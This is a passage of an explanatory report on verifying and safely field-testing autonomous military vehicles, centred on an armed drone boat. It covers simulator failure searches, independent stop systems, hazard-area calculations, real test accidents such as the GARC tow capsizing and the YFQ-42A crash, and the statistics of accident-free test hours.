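AI can now do much of the work of writing proofs, such as suggesting an invariant or writing the steps, and a conventional program then checks the result. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes this arrangement in chip design. If the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't give the engineers false confidence.

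In *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025), language models did much better on short proofs than on long ones, and sometimes repeated the same step seemingly endlessly. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that the tool DafnyPro, using a language model from 2024, scored 86% on a standard set of verification problems, 16 percentage points above the previous best. Another tool, VeriStruct, extended AI-assisted proof from single functions to whole modules for storing data.

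In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that language models still struggled to write complete proofs about systems software, so the researchers combined the models with conventional proof tools. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so these results probably understate what AI could do by late 2026.

When proofs take less work, engineers can verify larger programs and repeat the proofs after changes. But they still have to choose the right rule. If they write a rule about the speed the software commands instead of the turret's actual speed, AI may correctly prove something that doesn't protect anyone. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to match written requirements to code, and evaluated the method on a Lockheed Martin benchmark. This could save a lot of work,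 but a person should review the rule, because a proof checker can't check whether it is what the engineers meant.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

Most of the boat's main software is too large to verify, so the engineers must also test it in a simulated harbour. The simulator calculates how the boat moves, what its sensors detect and what nearby vessels do. The Department of Defense recommends running the exact software that will go on the vehicle, which may require a contract that gives testers access to it. It also recommends government-owned simulators, so that the evaluation is independent of the developer.

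Engineers can draw the first scenarios from the boat's requirements and the causes identified with STPA. They can also use standard encounters, such as the 22 high-risk Imazu scenarios in *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026), and score each run by how close the vessels came.

Other vessels in a simulation should react to the boat, but this is hard to model. According to *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), no standard existed for simulating vessels that respond to one another. The researchers built simulated vessels that follow the traffic rules and tested 4,049 critical situations. A harbour simulator would also need some boats that break the rules, since some real boats do.

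The engineers can't test every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with five settings each make almost 10 million combinations, and at a minute each, one computer would need more than 18 years to run them. They also can't safely infer how the boat will behave between the settings they test. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, warns that an autonomous system's behaviour may not change smoothly between test points. The boat might pass a test at 7 and 9 metres per second and fail at 8.

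Boundary search concentrates tests on conditions where a small change greatly alters the result. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's Range Adversarial Planning Tool looks for these conditions by fitting a statistical model to the results of earlier runs. It then proposes tests concentrated around them, while still covering other conditions.

A search can also treat the surroundings as an opponent. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), researchers changed other ships' routes to find ones that led to a collision. A known weakness of the ship under test was that it could consider threats only one at a time.

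Domain randomisation varies many conditions at once, such as lighting, rain, camera noise and engine response. It can reveal that a swimmer detector works only when the sun is high. But the ranges have to be realistic. Haugh and colleagues point out that a weakness that occurs only in heavy rain below −40°C is acceptable.

In failure-path testing, engineers deliberately cause faults and check what the software does next. They might cut the radio link, fill the memory or send two conflicting commands. The result can depend on timing. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, researchers simulated a pilot trying to take control of a small drone during take-off. The drone ignored every request in the first second, 65% of those between one and five seconds, and none after that. It accepted a request only after it had changed flight modes, which its developers hadn't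 known.

### One search for the drone boat

Suppose the engineers want to know whether the boat can lose track of a swimmer. The simulated boat travels at 8 metres per second in spray, detects her at 30 metres and starts to brake. A wave then hides her for three seconds. During the 60-second run, a kayak passes her at a random moment and a random distance of up to 50 metres. The engineers turn off the runtime monitor so that it can't mask faults in the main software.

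The engineers begin with 200 random runs, and the boat stops 10 metres short of the swimmer every time. These results don't show where to look next, so the engineers add a second score, the distance between the swimmer's real position and the position in the software's records. This error is under one metre in 198 runs but about four metres in the other two. In both, the kayak passed within 10 metres of the swimmer while the wave was hiding her.

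The engineers run 100 more tests around those conditions, and the boat hits the swimmer in 20 of them. In each collision, the kayak passed within 2 metres of her while she was hidden. The tracking program attached her record to the kayak and moved the record away with it, so the boat stopped braking and sped up again. By the time she reappeared, the boat was too close to stop. The requirement to remember a lost person for 60 seconds didn't help, because the software had never recorded her as lost.

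About one in 500 of the original combinations causes this collision, so 200 random runs had a two-in-three chance of missing it. The second score made the search much more efficient because it changed before anyone got hurt. The engineers can now move the kayak half a metre at a time to find the exact boundary, correct the tracking program and repeat all 300 runs. They should also search again from the beginning, because the correction may have introduced a different fault.

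### Checking the simulator against reality

A simulator can't reveal faults that depend on something it leaves out. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) notes that a widely used boat simulator simplifies vessel motion and has no radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Another has detailed physics but no integrated sensors. Neither would be suitable for testing whether spray interferes with the drone boat's radar.

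Engineers can check the simulator by having a person drive the real boat through a set of manoeuvres and repeating them in simulation. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the variation in the results as well as the average. If every simulated stop from 8 metres per second takes 20 metres and real stops take between 17 and 27, the averages may be similar, but the longest real stop would use 7 metres of the 10-metre safety margin.

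In one experiment in *Solgenia* (2025), a real test boat was 0.34 metres less accurate than its simulation and used 4.2 kilojoules more energy. That is close enough for many steering tests, but simulated camera images need a separate check for realism.

Fremont and colleagues measured how well simulated failures predicted real ones. Their car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and continued. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of the simulated cases. They then selected seven cases and ran them 23 times on a track with a pedestrian dummy:

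| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was good at finding dangerous cases, and one of them led to a collision with the dummy. But its distances were often wrong. In the run that was safe in simulation and unsafe on the track, the minimum distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres on the track. Track results also varied between repeats, with minimum distances from about 3 to 14 metres in five runs of one test. The experiment was small and used one car and one kind of crossing, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

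The drone researchers' search took 11,160 simulated tests and 248 hours of computing. Seventy-seven runs failed, and the researchers grouped these failures into 11 distinct problems. Three were false alarms caused by mistakes in their pass/fail rules, and eight were real software faults. They tried to reproduce six of the eight with a real drone and succeeded with four. The two they could not reproduce both involved a geofence (a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross), which the simulator represented badly.

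Simulators can miss faults as well as exaggerate them. *HIFuzz* (2023), from the same research group, describes a fault that disrupted about one in seven real take-offs for several months but never appeared in simulation.

If nobody checks the simulator, engineers may spend weeks correcting faults that exist only in simulation, and real faults may first appear in live tests. One precaution is to repeat failures in different simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure that occurs in three simulators as a real defect. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but all three could model waves incorrectly in the same way. The method also discards failures that only the most realistic simulator can reproduce.

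Some simulated successes also need a live test. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) proposes choosing successful runs in which the steering, the distance from the lane centre or the software's uncertainty was above the median. For the drone boat, engineers could start with runs where the swimmer detector's uncertainty was high but the boat stopped in time.

### Real hardware and stand-in boats

A desktop computer may run the boat's software faster than the boat's own computer does, so in the next stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the boat's computer and control electronics to the simulator. The simulator sends them artificial sensor signals and receives their commands. Engineers can then find out, before anyone is in the water, if the main software takes 1.5 seconds to react instead of the half-second in its stopping calculation. At 8 metres per second, the extra second would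 add 8 metres to the boat's stopping distance.

Testers should keep the test running for at least as long as a patrol, because some faults take hours to appear. For example, a program that never deletes old tracks might slow down only when its memory is nearly full. Testers can also disconnect cables and restart individual computers to check that the fallback controller takes over.

A surrogate is a stand-in vehicle that runs the same autonomous software. The Department of Defense describes starting with simulated physics models, then moving to small, low-cost drones and a modified fighter such as the X-62A, before installing the software on the intended aircraft. For the drone boat, engineers might start with a small electric boat and then use an unarmed eight-metre hull, with a camera in place of the gun to record where the barrel would have pointed.

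*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) tested the same navigation behaviours and safety filter on three uncrewed boats, each with different sensors, thrusters and control settings, alongside a small crewed boat. The test shows that software can move between hulls, though engineers may have to adjust a lot for each one. Trials on a lighter substitute boat can reveal that reflections on the water interfere with the camera, but not how far a six-tonne boat takes to stop or whether the gun's recoil shakes a connector loose.

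### Testing software that learns from examples

Learned components make all these stages harder. The swimmer detector is a neural network, so testers learn little from reading its code and mostly have to give it images and examine its outputs.

The results depend heavily on the training data. Haugh and colleagues mention image-analysis systems that learned to distinguish American from Russian military equipment by how brightly lit the pictures were. Similarly, if most of the drone boat's training pictures of swimmers came from sunny beaches, its detector might rely on bright water and fail at dusk.

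The test images therefore have to be separate from the training images. All the frames of one video have to go in the same set, because they look nearly identical. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. If 100 of 10,000 test images contain a swimmer, a detector that never reports one is 99% accurate. Testers need to measure how many swimmers the detector misses at each distance and in each kind of light.

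Even a carefully separated test set may be too easy. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) warn that a test score can create too much confidence because relying on it means assuming that future data will resemble past data. Small changes in the input, from sensor noise or a deliberate attack, can also cause a learned model to fail. Testers should include images from harbours that the developers never used for training.

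The model may also change after the tests. Suppose one version of the detector finds 950 of 1,000 test swimmers, and the next finds 970. The new version is better overall, but it might miss 15 swimmers that the old one found. If all 15 are children, the update may have made the boat more dangerous where families swim. The engineers should repeat every test on each new version and compare the individual results. They should also record which version will run in the first live test.

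### Recording what the software perceived and chose

When a test fails, a video of the collision won't usually reveal which part of the software was at fault. Cognitive instrumentation records the software's internal data as it runs, including what it detected, what it predicted and which action it chose. Four different faults could make the drone boat hit the same dummy swimmer:

| What the records contain | Where the fault is | Possible correction |
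|---|---|---|
| Salt on the lens hides the swimmer in every image | Sensor | Add a lens wiper |
| The image is clear, but the software classified her as a buoy | Perception | Train the detector on more pictures like this one |
| The software detected a swimmer but predicted that she would move out of the way | Reasoning | Assume that she might stop |
| The software predicted a collision but chose to keep going | Choice of action | Correct the planning program |

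Without these records, the engineers might retrain the detector when the fault is in the planning program. Fremont and colleagues replayed the records from their car's six unsafe track runs to find the likely causes. In the collision, the software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Another run involved a bad prediction. In the remaining four, the planning program kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and driving past.

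The records can also reveal faults in the boat when it passes a test. Tate argues that testers need evidence that a system does the right thing for the right reasons, because those reasons can also apply in untested situations. If the boat stops because it detected a swimmer, it will probably stop for the next one too, but if it stops because it mistook her orange cap for a buoy, it may hit someone with a black cap.

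The argument for instrumentation is strong, but good records are hard to get and use. A neural network produces far more numbers than anyone can read, and a small selection may leave out the cause of a fault. Some developers have the software produce its own explanations, but Haugh and colleagues point out that testers would also have to verify those explanations against the internal data.

Testers also need permission to see the data. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) report that testers had already been unable to examine how several systems made decisions because companies claimed the software was proprietary. They recommend building data recording into the system and securing the government's rights to the decision software. The programme should settle both in the first contract, because adding them after a failed test may be slow and expensive.

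## Protecting people in live tests of unfinished software

A drone boat's first live run will probably reveal faults that every earlier stage missed, so testers have to plan for the main software giving the most dangerous command at the worst moment, such as full throttle while someone on the dock is holding a mooring line. If the plan keeps people safe even then, testers can go ahead without trusting the software.

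### How far a runaway boat can travel

The hazard area is everywhere the boat, or anything it fires, could reach before someone stops it. Suppose the boat is travelling at its top speed of 18 metres per second when the test director presses the stop button and nothing happens. The plan allows 30 seconds for her to notice, try again and use a backup stop. In that time the boat travels 540 metres.

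The boat then has to slow down. If it is empty and brakes as hard as its engineers expect, it needs another 81 metres, for a total of 621. Fully loaded, it decelerates at only 1 metre per second squared and needs 162 metres, for a total of 702. A cautious planner would add 10 metres for position error and use 712. These figures assume reverse thrust, which a backup that only cuts the engine doesn't provide. Someone therefore has to drive the boat by hand beforehand, cut the engine at full speed and measure how far it coasts.

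The steering may fail too, so the hazard area is a circle of 1.6 square kilometres around the boat, and it moves with the boat. If the boat can go anywhere in a test box one kilometre long and 500 metres wide, people have to stay out of about 4.2 square kilometres.

All of this depends on the backup stop. If it also fails, the boat will keep going until it hits something or runs out of fuel. Ten minutes' fuel at full speed would take it almost 11 kilometres. Testers can at least load only as much fuel as the run needs.

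Live ammunition would make the hazard area far larger. A heavy machine-gun round can travel about 6.8 kilometres, so if faulty software could point the gun anywhere, people would have to stay out of roughly 145 square kilometres. Early runs therefore carry no ammunition, and the boat records when and where it would have fired. When live firing begins, the first shots should come from a boat moored at both ends, because if the boat turned, the steel stops on the gun mount would turn with it.

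Other people also have to know the boat is there. In August 2024 a pleasure boat on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot uncrewed boat collecting water samples for a US government agency. The NTSB responded in October 2026 with six recommendations for making such boats easier to notice and safer to operate (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). The same accident could easily happen on a test range that has been declared closed but is not guarded, so the drone boat needs bright lights, a radar reflector and guard boats around the edge of the area.

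### Stopping the boat without its software

The backup stop should share as little as possible with the boat's other systems. It could be a small radio receiver with its own battery and frequency, connected to a relay that cuts the engine. The director's transmitter sends a continuous signal, and the relay opens if the signal disappears for two seconds. A flat battery or a jammed radio therefore stops the boat, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous on a cleared range.

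Uncrewed aircraft on test ranges may carry a more drastic device called a flight termination system. It might shut down the engine or force the aircraft into a dive so that it comes down inside the cleared area. Using it usually destroys the aircraft, so the team has to agree before take-off who may use it and when. Otherwise someone may wait too long, hoping that an expensive prototype will recover.

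People near the boat need a stop button as well, because the crew of a chase boat will often see trouble before the director does. More buttons will mean more accidental stops, but an accidental stop does much less harm than a collision.

A geofence can trigger a stop automatically. Testers could draw two lines, with the runtime monitor braking the boat at the inner one and the backup cutting the engine at the outer one. The inner line should be far enough inside the outer one to allow for the monitor's switching distance. Both lines depend on an accurate reading of the boat's position, so someone ashore should also track it by radar. Researchers working with small drones found that simulators can represent geofences badly, so the testers should try both lines at low speed in the middle of a wide stretch of empty water.

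### From slow and empty to fast and crowded

The runs can then become harder in steps. This table gives the hazard radius at each step, again with 30 seconds' delay, a fully loaded boat and 10 metres for position error:

| Top speed (metres per second) | What else is on the water | Hazard radius (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | 105 |
| 8 | Buoys and floating dummies | 282 |
| 13 | Dummies and one remote-controlled boat | 485 |
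| 18 | Several remote-controlled boats | 712 |

The smaller circles are safe only if something physical limits the throttle. If the speed limit exists only in the software, a fault could take the boat to 18 metres per second even on its slowest run, so the testers would need the 712-metre circle from the start.

Crewed boats join the tests last. The speed then returns to 3 metres per second because the plan deliberately puts people inside the hazard area. By then, the programme needs an estimate of how often the software fails, and every crewed boat needs its own stop button.

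Testers also decide in advance which conditions a run must stay within. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) sets out such conditions for a neural network that flies one aircraft in formation with another. The network may fly only while a human pilot is inside the test range. The weather must be clear enough to fly by sight, the aircraft must stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude, and the formation may include only two aircraft. If anything falls outside the expected conditions, the pilots of both aircraft take control and end the test.

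For the drone boat, the stop criteria might look like this:

- The director ends the run if a vessel enters the hazard area, the boat moves without a command, or any other boat in the test stalls.
- She ends testing for the day if a stop button fails, a stop takes longer than predicted, or nobody can explain something the boat did.

The team should write these down before the day of the test, because a close deadline and limited time on an expensive range will make it easy to justify one more run.

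Everyone on the range also has to know which software is aboard, so the team freezes one version before the briefing. If an engineer corrects a fault at lunchtime, the corrected version goes back through the simulator, and live testing then starts again at 3 metres per second. A one-line change can swap knots for metres per second, so it has to go through the same steps, even though they are slow and engineers will want to skip them.

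### The boat that accelerated under tow

On 23 June 2025, towboats were taking several US Navy drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The boats were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, built by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, extracted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

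The plan was to keep the drone boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off until they were well out to sea. But an operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled the lock on its autonomy mode. In that mode, the L3Harris software was set to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects, but the boat was tied to a towboat. It sped off, swung back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned round and headed back at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain of a second towboat steered into its path, and a third towboat pulled the man out about three minutes after the drone boat first moved. He escaped serious injury.

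Official accounts were less detailed. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on, but who did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing a source with direct knowledge, that software failures and human error were both involved, including a breakdown in communication between the boat's own systems and the separate autonomy software. These accounts are fairly consistent. Someone made a mistake, and the boat's design let that mistake start an engine next to a person.

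The 80-metre rule is a safeguard that works only in some situations. It keeps the boat away from other vessels at sea, but it is dangerous under tow because the software can't satisfy it while the towline holds.

A physical break in the engine circuit would probably have prevented the accident, whatever command the operator on the dock sent. The towboat captain also could not take control of the boat behind him. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. These changes were sensible, but Manson doubts that adding buttons could solve the programme's wider problems.

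Two precautions did work. Other towboats were close enough to help, and the runaway boat carried no live ammunition because the programme's leaders were not yet comfortable putting it on an uncrewed vessel. About a year later, the Navy used this type of boat in a live-fire training exercise for the first time (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

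The accident suggests a simple routine for the armed drone boat. Before anyone passes a towline, a mechanic disconnects the engine by removing a key and gives the key to the towboat captain. The captain reconnects the engine only after the drone boat is outside the harbour, a small electric winch has released the line remotely, and the towboat has moved clear. He does this over a separate radio link that works only with the key in its transmitter. He also carries a stop button and can release the line from the towboat in an emergency.

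Recovery follows the reverse order. The towboat waits until the boat has stopped and a lamp wired directly to the engine and firing circuits shows that both are dead. It then approaches from the side away from the gun.

### Boats that stopped in the wrong place

In May 2025, a month before the tow accident, the Navy was launching 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore through the night until nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal described the incident in a November 2025 investigation, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

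The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and of misguidance by the company, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Journal noted that such comments were unusual in a routine report.

According to TBPN Digest (2025), Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, complained that the newspaper had presented ordinary development setbacks, such as a boat correctly stopping after a faulty command, as evidence of systematic failure.

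Luckey has a point about the fallback, because an idling boat is much less dangerous than one that speeds off with a towboat behind it. But the test plan also has to cover what happens after the boats stop. If a towboat needs 40 minutes for each drone boat, three towboats need almost seven hours to clear 30, and the drifting boats may be in a shipping lane for much of that time. Thirty boats with the same wrong setting are a clear case of common-cause failure. A better plan would have tried the configuration on one boat, then on a few, and never launched more than the towboats could collect quickly.

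In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, a boat made by Saronic stalled, and a BlackSea boat ran into its starboard side while officials were trying to fix a software problem. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the BlackSea boat hitting a wave at high speed, riding over the other boat's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course.

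The missing safeguard seems to be a rule that every boat must stop when one stalls. A boat at 18 metres per second covers 500 metres in 28 seconds, so a director busy with the stalled boat could easily notice the other one too late. With a single button for the whole fleet, she could stop every boat before anyone started to diagnose the fault. The moving boat's collision avoidance should have been another safeguard, but it either failed to detect a large object in open water or failed to act on it.

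Neither boat had anyone aboard, so the collision damaged only equipment. If a technician had climbed onto the stalled boat to restart its computer, the collision could have killed him. Nobody should board a stalled boat until the engines of all the other boats are off.

### The drone fighter that miscalculated its balance

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics built for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, whose drones are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 6 April 2026 one crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

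An autopilot of this kind uses a model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move each control surface. If the real balance point is further back than in the model, a command for a gentle climb can raise the nose too far, and the correction can then also be too large. This explanation is general because the company hasn't published the exact sequence of events. The same problem develops more slowly in the drone boat when its monitor uses a weight of four tonnes but the boat weighs six.

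The YFQ-42's autopilot was new. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said the company's standard autopilot had flown for 9.3 million hours on nearly 700,000 sorties, while the new one had made about 43 flights (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The standard version flies long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard, but the new one has to handle sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft, and its limits have to change with speed. A good record with one autopilot is therefore weak evidence about the other, even though the same company wrote both.

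The fault was in the autopilot, not the part of the software that people tend to worry about. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flight, while separate mission software acts as the "AI pilot" and gives it instructions. Even a perfect AI pilot could not have saved the aircraft, because the autopilot turned its commands into the wrong movements.

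The choice of location protected people. After the crash, the company's spokesman said that established procedures and safeguards had worked, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable with regard to people's safety because the desert below was empty and nobody was aboard. The aircraft lacked a second way to recover that didn't depend on the faulty calculation. Providing one would be difficult just after take-off, when an aircraft is low and slow and has only seconds to recover.

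Flights resumed about six weeks later, after a joint review by the company and the Air Force and a software correction.

### Learned pilots in a crewed jet

Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI programs that had learned to fly in simulation controlled the X-62A, the modified F-16, on 21 flights, ending with dogfights against a crewed F-16. The work was part of a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research.

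The programs started in simulated F-16s, where they won all five fights against human pilots. But Defense News (2024) reports that they had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. In December 2022 they flew the real jet 12 times against simulated opponents, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says they stayed within real airspace boundaries. They did not face a crewed opponent until September 2023, when they flew defensively before moving on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes.

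In those passes the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second. No pilot can be relied on to notice and correct a wrong turn in that time, so much of the protection had to come from the separation distance and the earlier, slower flights.

The X-62A always carried safety pilots who could disconnect the AI independently. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the 21 flights and that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Defense News reports more broadly that the two pilots aboard never had to take over flying.

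This is a very good result, but 21 flights is a small sample, and both accounts rely on the organisations that ran the tests. Officials declined to say how often the AI won. Their stated aim was to show that they could test such software safely. The record supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the AI would be safe without the pilots.

The volume of changes need not contradict the rule about freezing software, because the strict freeze matters most for the safeguards, at least in runs where they could catch any mistake the changed software made. Engineers could switch AI programs in minutes, and sometimes upload new software while the jet was in the air, because the means of disconnecting the AI was separate from the AI itself. A laboratory official said the jet's safety trip system was key to this pace, since a team could fly a program, update it and fly it again within hours without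 running into safety problems.

The safety pilots also had a much easier job than the operator in the fatal Uber test, who was alone and monitoring a familiar route for the seventy-fourth time. The two pilots were trained test pilots, and each flight was a short series of planned manoeuvres in which they expected something to go wrong.

The drone boat is large enough to copy part of this arrangement. For early runs, a helmsman could ride aboard with a lever that mechanically disconnects the main software from the throttle and steering. She would feel a wrong turn at once, without a radio delay. But the boat might hit something at speed, so it makes sense to have her aboard for slow runs and to steer in and out of harbour. She should get off before the boat does anything that could throw her into the water.

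### Which failures are worth having

After the YFQ-42A crash, the Air Force argued that losing an aircraft in testing can be acceptable. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programmes, said in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* that the response had validated a policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has also said the programme learns even by "failing forward". Alexander said the company moves quickly because the customer wants it to.

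Live tests of unfinished software can prevent more losses than they cause. Suppose a fault destroys a boat once in every 50 trips. A test programme would lose about one boat finding it. If nobody found it, a fleet of 100 boats each making one trip a week would lose about two boats a week, possibly with an enemy nearby.

In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) also raises a reasonable concern that people who expect punishment for failed tests will hide faults instead of correcting them. Wood gives the example of six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 as they crossed the International Date Line. The aircraft got home and engineers soon corrected the fault, but a manufacturer afraid of bad publicity might have kept its aircraft away from the line until a war sent them across it.

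The Department of Defense's own guidebook advises much more caution about this approach. Besides criticising "fly-fix-fly", it warns that an impatient "fail fast" culture produces fragile solutions that fail in safety-critical ways. It adds that prominent accidents in tests can make people reject systems that the military needs. Reuters reported that after the boat accidents the department indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, which gives some support to this last warning.

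The two sides are partly talking about different risks. "Test risk" can mean the loss of a prototype, which a programme can reasonably accept to save time, or the death of a towboat captain, who gets nothing from the faster schedule and may not know how unfinished the software is. Failing fast is right when the hazard area is empty, the stops are independent and the records will reveal the cause, but not when people are within reach. It is also wrong for the stops themselves, because a failed stop removes the protection that made the other failures acceptable.

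By this standard, the YFQ-42A crash was tolerable but the tow accident was not. The May exercise falls in between, since the boats stopped safely but drifted among other vessels. DroneXL (2025) reports that two Altius drones, also made by Anduril, crashed in Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in November 2025, one of them from 8,000 feet. If the ground below was clear, those crashes were tolerable too.

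A tolerable failure can still be wasteful. Ground tests with different fuel loads might have exposed a wrong weight or balance, although they might have missed an error that appears only at certain speeds. Helfrich's claim that the response validated the policy is too strong, because one would expect a crash followed by a successful repair from a careless programme as well as a careful one. Better evidence would be that cheaper tests could not have found the fault and that engineers had since searched for others like it.

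Risk taken in testing also replaces operational risk only if the programme has time to use what it learns. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reported the production contracts in June, about ten weeks after the crash. That may have been long enough to correct one autopilot error, but it was a short time to gain much experience with an autopilot that had flown about 43 times.

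Delay can also harm people. In June 2026 a Saronic drone boat rescued a helicopter crew who had come down at sea (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The Navy had sent the boat to the region in March, eight months after the collision off California. If the Navy had withdrawn all such boats until they were free of faults, this one would not have been there to rescue the crew.

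Test programs can probably relax some safety rules with little loss of safety. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test safety policies to autonomous systems to make testing more efficient. A cheap drone over an empty range, for example, needs fewer precautions than a crewed jet. But the key to the engine circuit and the towboat captain's stop button added very little time, and the X-62A's separate safety system made testing faster.

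## How much testing is enough

Suppose the drone boats pass their live tests and then run for several months without hurting anyone. The lowest accident rate this record can support depends on how long the boats ran, whether their software stayed the same and how closely the tests resembled real patrols.

### What an accident-free record supports

If accidents happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of running for *T* hours without one is e^(−*rT*), which is about 5% when *rT* is 3. So if the boats run for 3/*r* hours without an accident, either the true rate is below *r* or the testers had luck that comes at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*.

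| Accident rate to rule out, per hour | Accident-free hours needed | Time for ten boats running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 342 years |

A long test programme could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but nobody could test for long enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 10 million, which might be a reasonable target for the worst outcomes, such as the gun killing a bystander.

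One accident during the test raises the time needed to demonstrate the 1-in-10,000 target from 30,000 hours to about 47,000. Even if the boats are twice as safe as the target, with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, they have a 78% chance of at least one accident in 30,000 hours. They need to be several times safer than the target to have a good chance of completing the 30,000 hours without an accident.

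An accident-free record is a weaker forecast than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should give it only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 30,000 failure-free hours, that means a 50% chance of a failure in the next 30,000, which a fleet of 100 boats, each running 2,000 hours a year, would cover in about eight weeks.

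The calculation also assumes that test hours resemble service hours. Running ten boats at once collects the hours ten times as fast as running one, so the test covers less of the year. A hazard that appears on one day a year, such as a swimming race across the harbour, has only about a one-in-three chance of falling within the 125 days. The calculation further assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they are counting near misses and their instruments detect only half of them, 30,000 hours with none recorded support a maximum rate of 2 per 10,000 hours.

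### When the software changes

If engineers update the software every two weeks and restart the count each time, ten boats collect only 3,360 hours on each version. If there are no accidents, those hours support a rate of about 9 accidents per 10,000 hours. After a year, the boats will have run for 87,600 hours, which would support a rate of about 1 accident per 29,000 hours if they all counted, but the newest version will still have no more than 3,360 hours.

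Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program. They see only one way to gain confidence in a correction from operating experience, which is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. This is a reason to discard the hours logged on earlier versions, even though doing so seems too strict when most updates leave most of the code unchanged.

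*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence across a software change when there is reason to believe the change was an improvement. As a simple example, suppose the engineers are 95% sure that the old version meets the target and 90% sure that the update hasn't made it worse. They can then be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target. After a second update like this, the lower bound is 75%, and after six it is 35%. Even if they are 99% sure about each update, 26 updates in a year reduce it to 69%.

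Keeping parts of the software separate helps because test hours still count for the parts that didn't change. The X-62A's AI programs changed constantly during its 21 flights, so the flights are better evidence for the safety system that could disconnect those programs than for any one of them. The drone boat programme could change the main software freely while looking for faults, then freeze it for the 125 days of testing. If it added improvements during those four months, it would have to start the test again.

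### The YFQ-42A's 43 flights

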